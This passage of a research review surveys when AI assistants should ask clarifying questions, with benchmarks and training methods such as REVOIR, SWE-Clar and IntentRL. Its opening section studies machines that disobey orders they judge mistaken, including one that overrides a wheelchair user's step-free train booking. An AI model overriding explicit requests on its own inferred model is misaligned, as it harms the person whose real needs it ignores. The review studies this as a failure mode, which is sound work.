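The argument also depends on the truth being among the possibilities the machine considers. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that receives a series of orders, uses them to infer the person's reward function, and does what it calculates to be best. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the machine's model of the person is correct, it can do better than a machine that follows every order. As it learns more, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

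The result changes if the assistant's model of a person leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose its model of a traveller covers only price and journey time. The traveller uses a wheelchair and asks for a train that has step-free access but is slower and more expensive than another. No weighting of price and time could make that train the best choice, so the assistant will conclude that the request is a mistake and book the faster train, whatever probabilities it assigns to different weightings.

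Milli and colleagues found that leaving features out of their machine's model made the machine less obedient than it should have been, while adding irrelevant ones made it more obedient. A machine with missing features could do worse than one that simply followed orders, so they recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

They also suggest a way to detect the problem. A machine that estimates preferences by finding those that best explain the orders so far should nearly always obey the first order. If it is about to refuse, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that loses confidence and chooses not to act when a person does something its model can't explain. For an assistant that can talk, either reaction would be a good reason to ask, "Why that train?"

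### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Real requests don't come with a list of intents and their probabilities. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues presented REVOIR, a method that uses a language model to estimate everything the calculation needs. It treats the conversation as an assistance game and needs no extra training. One of the questions they tested it on was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. With three candidate intents and invented weights, the method works like this:

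1. The model proposes candidate intents and scores how well they fit the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the 1947 film, 0.3 for the 1994 remake and 0.1 for the 1973 television film. (In the question-answering tests, REVOIR used five candidates.)
2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each intent. "Edmund Gwenn" is right only for the 1947 film, so the value of acting is 0.6.
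3. It proposes several questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under every intent. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. For "Do you mean the original or a remake?", the reply "the original" leads to a score of 1. The reply "a remake" leaves weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the best single answer scores 0.75. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.
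4. REVOIR subtracts the cost of the messages and asks the best question if this is worth more than acting. In this case it asks, because 0.9 is greater than 0.6. Once the real user replies, the process starts again.

If the user can correct an answer, answering can also reveal what they want. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, which here gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If a correction would reveal the true intent, answering right away is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Asking first is also worth 1, since the user could correct any remaining mistake. The question no longer adds value, so REVOIR answers immediately.

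These tests used a simplified penalty for sending messages. There was no penalty up to a word limit, usually 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the penalty then rose with length. A short question would therefore have carried no penalty even if it interrupted someone's work. The general method allows other penalties, including one for receiving a wrong answer, but someone has to decide how large they are.

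### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with other methods on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. These included ReAct, a widely used method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting without calculating the value of asking a question, and a version of REVOIR that maximised expected information gain. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

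With GPT-5.4-mini and no opportunity for corrections, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than ReAct. The uncertainty-based methods were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's main advantage was that it asked fewer questions. It scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions, while ReAct scored 0.541 after 3.8. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495, and a model that was given the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619, so there was limited room for improvement.

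REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, as the theory predicts. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest word limit, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, so users had to clarify less often overall. The version based on information gain still asked 8.5 questions, and its users also made 1.7 corrections. At the lowest word limit, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but users made 1.3 corrections, so the total rose slightly to 2.3.

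Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often handled ambiguity without asking, by listing the answers for several interpretations, such as the actors in four versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than the methods that asked questions. The scoring favoured such lists because it didn't penalise length, but four names are quick to read and may be less trouble than answering a question. An assistant can't cover several interpretations this way when it is buying non-refundable tickets.

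More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini, using ReAct, asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its accuracy improved only slightly and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

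### Results on household tasks

The other test, ADAPT, is a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. An assistant has to prepare breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The assistant's score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions asked |
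|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | About 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

When its instructions included profiles of example users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for "familiar" users. The trained method satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The 56% is the fairer figure because familiar users' own profiles were among the examples, so the assistant could partly recognise them instead of working out what they wanted.

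REVOIR's performance depended as much on how it represented the user's possible preferences as on its decision rule. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, another version that compared six complete profiles satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. Calculating the value of a question helps little if none of the candidate profiles resembles the user.

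Language models played all the users in both tests. On the question-answering task, a small check with human readers found that they agreed with 72 of 89 of the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer. The readers were more lenient, accepting 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated users had rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections. (A later section covers how far results with simulated users apply to people.)

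REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, because it assumes that the assistant will act as soon as it has an answer. This can make the assistant stop asking too early. Suppose the assistant is again buying the non-refundable ticket and is 95% sure of its guess, answers are right 90% of the time, and each question now subtracts only 0.5 points. An assistant using REVOIR would buy the ticket without asking, because one answer would not change which ticket it bought. It could instead ask once, and ask again in different words only if the first answer contradicted its guess. If mistakes in the two answers are independent, this plan is worth about 8.9 points, compared with 8.5 for buying immediately.

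## Do current AI assistants ask when they should?

Current AI assistants do not reliably ask when they should. When researchers remove a necessary detail from a task, most agents carry on without asking for it, and those that ask often do so after much of the work is done. How often an agent asks varies widely with the model and the software around it. Records of real use are harder to interpret because they show which questions an assistant asked, but not which ones it should have asked.

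### Misunderstandings in real conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its chat website in April and May 2026. They looked for friction, which they define as anything in the conversation that impedes or slows the user's progress towards a goal. They found it in 49.7% of conversations and sorted those by where the trouble started:

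| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user said too little and the model then misread the request | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly because it couldn't do the task or made something up | 38.6% |
| The user alone, nearly always by saying too little | 19.4% |

Altogether, the user had said too little in about 61% of the conversations with friction, which is 30% of all the conversations.

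The 30% figure counts conversations with friction, not conversations in which Claude should have asked a question. The definition of friction includes clarification loops, so a conversation in which Claude sensibly asked "which version?" may be included. Some friction also helped, for example when users came to understand a software bug by going back and forth with Claude. The percentages are approximate too, because a language model assigned the labels. The researchers had checked each type of label by hand on only ten conversations, revising the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all ten.

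In about half of the conversations with friction, users corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing themselves, and 62% of those conversations ended productively. Conversations about high-stakes work were nearly twice as long as those about trivial matters (12.4 turns against 6.5), but users' wording was only 21% more specific on the researchers' scale. An assistant therefore can't assume that a request is complete just because the task is important.

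### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic, apparently reading Anthropic's chart, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

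Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
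| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were clearly about what the request meant, although asking the user to choose between approaches can also reveal what they want. Nearly a third of the interruptions were to supply context or corrections, and a well-chosen question might have prevented some of them.

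Claude asks more often than users interrupt it, but that doesn't show that it asks enough. Users don't interrupt over mistakes they haven't noticed, and they seem to get better at noticing with practice, since new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data also end in early 2026, and several models have been released since then.

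When an AI agent offers a user two options and argues for one, the user's answer may mostly reflect the agent's own guess about what they want. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what caused what, analysed data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. These were technical judgements, though, and people may be harder to sway on matters of personal taste.

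### What happens when details are missing

*SWE-Clar*, an October 2026 benchmark of software projects with incomplete requirements, shows how much a missing detail can matter. Its 100 tasks come from freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could question a simulated client first, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

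Part of this gain comes from details that nobody could guess, such as the exact command that should start the program. The tests can't run without these details, though a real client might accept a different command. Even so, asking questions closed only 62% of the gap between no information and full information for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

Seven other models took the version with questions. GPT-6 Astra did best at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%), Claude Fable 5.1 (60%), GPT-5.6 Sol (57%), Qwen-3.8 Max (55%), GLM-5.3 (54%) and Kimi K3 (49%). With 100 tasks, each score could easily be off by nine or ten points, so the order near the top is unreliable. Models also sometimes misunderstood what the client told them, giving wrong answers on about 3 to 6% of the fully explained requirements, depending on the model.

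All these agents had instructions to ask, so their scores don't show whether they would have asked without them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

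Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how well the agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average on the complete version of the task. This estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that one question would recover all the missing information.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
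|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When an agent isn't told the goal, the user can usually see that it failed because the work is unfinished. Agents that aren't told the constraints finish just as often as those that are, but they break a rule in the process. Answering their questions would barely have helped, because they rarely asked about constraints.

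It is somewhat unfair to penalize an agent for breaking a rule it never saw. If the user's employer has banned an airline, an agent can't tell that from "book me a trip to Lyon", and it can't ask about every rule that might exist. But when the constraints were ambiguous rather than missing, agents still finished the task within the rules only 34% of the time, less than half their rate with complete instructions.

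Agents asked something in about 14% of runs across the incomplete versions. The average was 26.6% in a harness called NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three.

### When an answer comes too late

In a long task, an answer also has to arrive in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They express the loss as an upper limit on the value of being told a missing detail $d$ at time $t$:

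$$V_d(t) \le V_d(0)\,(1 - C_d(t))$$

$V_d(0)$ is the value of knowing the detail from the start, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If 60% of those actions depended on a guess about the quarters, the answer is worth at most 40% of its initial value. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

To measure the loss, Gulati and colleagues took away the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing detail at set points. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks take 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs take up to 121.

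| Missing detail | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Which data to use, tool tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Which data to use, code repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal a tenth of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, while learning it at 30% gave only a quarter of the benefit. In code repair, learning the goal still helped near the end, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo other actions. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. Their code-repair results contradict this, and the clearest evidence for it is the fall from 33% to 25%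 in the second row, a difference of about two cases out of 28. It is safer to conclude that an agent should settle the goal within its first few steps and can leave some other details until later.

Real clients seem to reveal most requirements early. In the freelance conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so an agent that asks questions only at the start could miss some of them.

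Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask whenever they liked, in 100 sessions each on office tasks with something missing:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not given |

They call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task lacked something, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much. Some of the gaps were harmless, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 questions in the sessions where it asked, so a few of its questions were probably unnecessary. An earlier benchmark, LHAW, also found that GPT-5.2 gained the least from each question and that Gemini models asked too little. The success rates don't show which model asked better, because the tasks were hard even with full information.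 All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why agents ask too little

One common explanation is that developers train models to give a complete answer in a single reply. In much of this training, people or other models compare replies. A rater comparing an itinerary with a clarifying question can use the itinerary immediately, but the question helps only in later messages that the rater never sees. Raters may therefore favour answers, and models would learn to produce them.

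The recent tests give this account only indirect support. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had the same tool for asking questions and worked on the same tasks, yet their rates ranged from 52% to zero. A habit that all chat models pick up from rated replies can't by itself explain a difference that large. The details of each company's training might, but none of these experiments varied the training. (A later section covers methods that do.)

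There is more direct evidence that tests reward guessing. *SWE-Clar*'s survey of coding benchmarks includes SWE-Lancer, which also uses paid freelance jobs but has no client to ask. AM-Bench counts a task as unfinished when the agent stops to ask a necessary question. Suppose an agent's best guess is right 30% of the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time with an answer. Asking raises its score from 30 to 80 if a user is there to answer, but lowers it to 0 if there is no user. A developer who uses a test with no user to choose between versions of a model will pick the one that guesses. This shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of the behaviour it has caused. Some newer benchmarks try to correct this incentive. HiL-Bench, for example, penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they need help.

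The harness also affects how often models ask. The same five models asked roughly two and a half to three times as often in NullClaw as in the other harnesses, so they could ask more than they usually did. Huang and colleagues conclude that asking varies more between harnesses than between models, but this conclusion depends almost entirely on NullClaw, since the other three harnesses differed by only about two percentage points. Giving models more time to think may not help, because in the tests of REVOIR, extra reasoning didn't make ordinary models better at deciding when to ask.

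### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec generally favours making a sensible guess and stating it. For agents, the October 2025 version adds that the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask as appropriate. This is close to the value-of-information rule, but it is only a default. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers the February 2025 version, lists the rule about stating assumptions and asking as a guideline, which developers and users can override. A company building a product on the model can therefore tell it not to ask.

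Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. It calls a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty an important safety property and encourages other developers to train for it. It also opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although one might expect the opposite from the companies' statements. The sessions covered one set of office tasks and used older models, but they suggest that a company's published intentions are a poor guide to how often its assistant will ask.

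### The case for few questions in long tasks

People who run many agents have little attention to spare for each one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the study's finding that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents may not matter much, but it is a great loss if an employee spends the day answering them.

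Suppose someone supervises six agents, and each question takes 15 seconds to answer and another minute to recover from the interruption. The questions take up seven and a half minutes of each hour if every agent asks once an hour, and 45 minutes if every agent asks once every ten minutes.

Many wrong guesses are also easy to fix. Programmers can test code and restore an earlier version. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. Agents can therefore save most of their questions for those few actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

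Experienced users seem to prefer letting an AI agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more, so they were still watching the work. This approach suits software, where mistakes tend to show up in tests, better than a field such as law, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

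An assistant should still ask about the goal at the start, when the user is present and the answer is most useful. Later questions are harder to handle because the user may have left. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticises one attempt to deal with this. A version of the agent released on 1 July 2026 gave users 60 seconds to answer a question and continued without them if they didn't. The timer keeps unanswered questions from holding up the work, but it applies equally to a question about the colour of a button and one about deleting a database, and only the first is safe to guess.

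## How are assistants taught to ask useful questions?

Developers teach an assistant to ask useful questions by letting it practise, usually on simulated users, and rewarding it for what its questions achieve. In the method with the best evidence from real people, developers trained a small model to ask about missing details of a picture. People who used the trained model got closer to the picture they wanted and answered fewer questions.

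### Comparisons that people can answer

Some of the early work involved robots. People find it hard to show a robot arm exactly how to move, and harder to score a movement. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, instead asked people to pick the better of two movements. Their program considered many possible reward functions and designed each pair of movements so that the answer would rule out as many as possible. In a driving simulation, it learned the right reward function faster than programs that didn't choose their questions.

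Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this approach. Suppose a robot knows only that someone wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues even proved that a pair of identical movements gets the best possible score under the earlier rule. They chose questions by expected information gain instead, which they write as

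$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $q$ is the answer, and $\omega$ is the person's preferences. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the person's uncertainty when answering. For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are about 1 bit, so the robot gains almost nothing. For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't ask whether a user would rather leave at 8:02 or 8:04. If the robot instead asks about 2 against 8, has no idea which the person prefers, and the person answers correctly 90% of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

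In tests with 15 people using simulations and 12 using a real robot, participants found these questions easier to answer. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the robot should stop asking when no remaining question's gain outweighs its penalty. Someone still has to set that penalty by deciding how much of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

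### Language models as interviewers

The robots could learn only about features that a programmer had listed, such as speed or distance from obstacles, but a language model can ask about anything people can put into words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-4 to interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgements on new cases. They call this method generative active task elicitation (GATE). The 388 participants said which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

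GPT-4 predicted participants' judgements better when it had asked them yes-or-no questions than when it had read a paragraph they wrote about their preferences. This was true on all three subjects, though the difference for stealing bread could be due to chance. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu, so the written rule was a poor guide to what they wanted. The interviews did not noticeably change people's preferences, since those who were interviewed and those who wrote paragraphs judged the new cases similarly.

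GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions but no training in which ones work. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller model on its own most successful questions. They invented 110 users and gave GPT-4 a description of each one. GPT-4 then wrote ideal answers to everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak. The smaller model couldn't see the description and held ten short conversations with the simulated user. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks.

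Raters usually see a clarifying question but not the answer it leads to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) addressed this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* by simulating several users who mean different things by the same request. They let each user reply to the question, then scored it by how many users ended up with the right answer. Suppose five people ask something about football, and three mean the American game. A direct answer about American football satisfies only those three, while asking which game they mean could satisfy everyone. If all five mean the same game, both replies satisfy everyone, and the method favours answering directly.

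Models trained on these scores gave answers that matched what the different users wanted about 5% better than models trained on ordinary ratings. They were also about 3% more accurate at judging when a question was necessary. This is some direct evidence that how developers collect ratings affects how well models ask. But the tie-break penalizes asking only very weakly. A question that helps one user in a hundred would still score higher than a direct answer, even though the other ninety-nine would have to reply without any benefit.

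According to Pranav and colleagues, CollabLLM (2025) rewards a model for how simulated conversations turn out beyond a single reply, combining task success, efficiency and engagement. In a later test on research requests, 18% of the CollabLLM model's questions matched something the simulated user wanted, compared with 11% for the questions built into OpenAI's research agent.

### Rewarding the recovery of hidden details

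To train an assistant this way, researchers need to know whether each conversation uncovered the information that mattered. Pranav and colleagues made this possible by hiding the information themselves. They took 479 detailed descriptions of photographs and used a language model to split each one into 20 to 45 details. The model also rated each detail's importance from 0 to 1 and wrote a question to check for it, such as "Is the background a blue sky?" The researchers then hid 1 to 15 details at random, choosing important ones more often, and had a model turn the rest into a short request.

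The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. During training with patient users, it asked exactly as many questions as there were hidden details and then wrote a complete description of the picture. Another model ran the checks on this description to calculate the recovered share:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

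Here $k$ is the number of hidden details, $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the assistant's description includes that detail and 0 if it doesn't.

One of the requests describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details:

| Hidden detail | Importance |
|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 |
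| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 |
| The sign has a black outline | 0.7 |
| The sky is blue | 0.7 |
| The light pole extends to the left | 0.7 |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 |
| The birds sit apart | 0.6 |
| There is a tree | 0.5 |

Suppose the assistant's questions reveal the horse and buggy, the direction they face, the blue sky and the tree. These four details have a total importance of 2.8 out of 5.4, so the recovered share is 52%. If every detail counts equally, the share is four out of eight, or 50%. Pranav and colleagues used equal weights for both training and reporting results, because the assistants ranked in the same order either way.

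The assistant made 32 attempts at each request. If those attempts recovered three of the eight details on average, one that recovered five scored 0.25 above average, and training made its questions and description a little more likely in future. An attempt that recovered one detail scored 0.25 below average and became less likely. Comparing attempts at the same request kept the assistant from getting credit just because a picture was easy to guess.

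### Results with simulated users

With patient simulated users, who answered every question, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% afterwards. The improvement didn't come from better guessing, because when the assistant couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards. It asked one question per hidden detail, so it recovered about one extra detail for every eight questions before training, and about two for every three afterwards.

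Training did not teach the assistant when to stop. When Pranav and colleagues let it choose when to stop, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details, it asked patient users about 1.9 fewer questions than there were details to find. Letting it choose lowered recovery by 7 to 13 percentage points across both trained versions and both kinds of simulated user, probably because the assistant had always asked a fixed number of questions in training and had never practised deciding whether to ask another. Letting it practise with the same reward could make it ask too many questions. The reward subtracts nothing for the user's time, so the assistant would have no reason to stop while another question might uncover something.

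Pranav and colleagues also trained a version with impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when they tested both versions on impatient users, the one trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. This may be partly because the details were weighted equally. If the assistant earns as much reward for the tree as for the horse and buggy, it has little to gain from asking about the horse and buggy first.

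The researchers checked whether the assistant had learned to exploit the simulated user by asking vague questions that drew out everything at once. Only 1% of the details in the answers were ones it hadn't asked about at all. But it did favour fairly broad questions. It asked for about four fifths of the details by topic, such as the background, rather than specifically, and 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details. This strategy is sensible when the number of questions is limited but the work needed to answer each one is not.

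### The study with 76 people

Pranav and colleagues then ran a study whose plan they had published before collecting the data. Each of 76 people completed six rounds, three with the untrained assistant and three with the one trained on patient users. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. The assistant then produced one image. Participants expected a bonus for close matches.

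| Average per session | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The first two rows show how much closer the result came to the original after the questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant's questions improved the results about twice as much. The gains are small in absolute terms, partly because participants' requests were already fairly detailed, typically 74 words long. The trained assistant also used about half as many tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces, mostly because it reasoned less before each question. Developers pay for computing roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

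Its advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but there was no significant difference when they answered none or one. This fits the result from simulations that training improved how it asked questions but not how it guessed what people wanted.

However, each question took more effort to answer. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more that began with phrases like "What specific details should be included". Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough. They might also have stopped because these questions were more tiring, but the study didn't measure mental effort.

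The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had a definite answer to give, unlike many travellers. Both assistants also kept asking questions until the participant stopped them. The study therefore shows that training can improve what an assistant asks, but not that it can teach an assistant when to ask.

### Training by information gain

Deng and colleagues gave their model a way to learn when to stay silent. Their reward measures how much more probable the user's true goal becomes, in the model's own estimate, once it has the answer:

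$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

$G^*$ is a written statement of the goal, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and answer. If an answer raises the typical probability of each token in $G^*$ from 20% to 25%, the reward is about 0.22. If the answer is a distraction and the probability falls from 20% to 18%, the reward is about −0.11. Asking nothing gives a reward of zero, so the model does better by staying silent when the expected reward for a question is negative.

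The simulated user in this training revealed information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. With a more forthcoming user, the model could have earned high rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

Deng and colleagues used the trained model as an adviser that decides whether to ask the user a question while a separate agent does the work. They tested it with five agents on simulated retail and airline tasks. The adviser asked about 1.2 questions per task, and the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and left the success rate at 23.0%. Deng and colleagues also gave one of the agents the user's complete goal from the start. It succeeded on 18.0% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when it had only the vague request and 17.8% when it also had the trained adviser. The questions therefore gave this agent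 nearly all the benefit of a complete request, but that benefit was small because the agent was weak.

### IntentRL

Luo and colleagues trained a model called IntentRL to question users before a research agent starts a long report. Someone who asks for "a report about deep research agents" may be a product manager who cares only about commercial products. To create unstated wishes like this, the researchers removed constraints from detailed research requests and took requirements, such as covering market trends, from the rubrics used to grade the finished reports.

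Researchers generated 2,347 exchanges from 50 original requests, ordered so that each question came only after any question it depended on had been answered. They trained an early version of the model on these exchanges, had it talk to a simulated user, and trained the final model on both sets of conversations. The final model earned reward for questions close in meaning to a user's hidden wish and lost reward for repeating itself or going off topic.

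In conversations with simulated users, 36% of IntentRL's questions matched a hidden wish, twice CollabLLM's share. IntentRL's questions covered 27% of the hidden wishes, compared with 13% for CollabLLM. (One passage in the paper swaps the definitions of these two measures, but the paper's discussion of longer conversations fits the definitions used here.) Without the practice conversations, only 23% of IntentRL's questions matched a hidden wish.

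The reports improved too. With OpenAI's research agent, the overall score was 36.6 without questions, 40.3 with the agent's own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's. But the simulated users' wishes came partly from the grading rubrics, so a good question could reveal what the report would be graded on. Another test took the wishes from profiles of real people. With Qwen's research agent, IntentRL scored 6.17 for personalisation, barely above CollabLLM's 6.11, while asking no questions scored 5.73. This second test is probably a better guide to how much IntentRL would improve on earlier methods in practice.

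### Choosing what to reward

Pranav and colleagues reward the final description, so their assistant has to ask good questions and use the answers. Deng and colleagues reward what the answer reveals about the goal, whether or not the agent can act on it. Luo and colleagues reward the wording of the question, so IntentRL can earn the full reward for asking a product manager which base models the report should cover, even if the manager doesn't know what a base model is.

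Having a language model judge whether a question looks good worked worse than any of these. When Deng and colleagues tried it, one agent's success rate on airline tasks was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% with the information-gain reward and 14.3% with no questions. When Luo and colleagues replaced their similarity measure with a model's judgement, the share of questions that matched a hidden wish fell from 36% to 4%.

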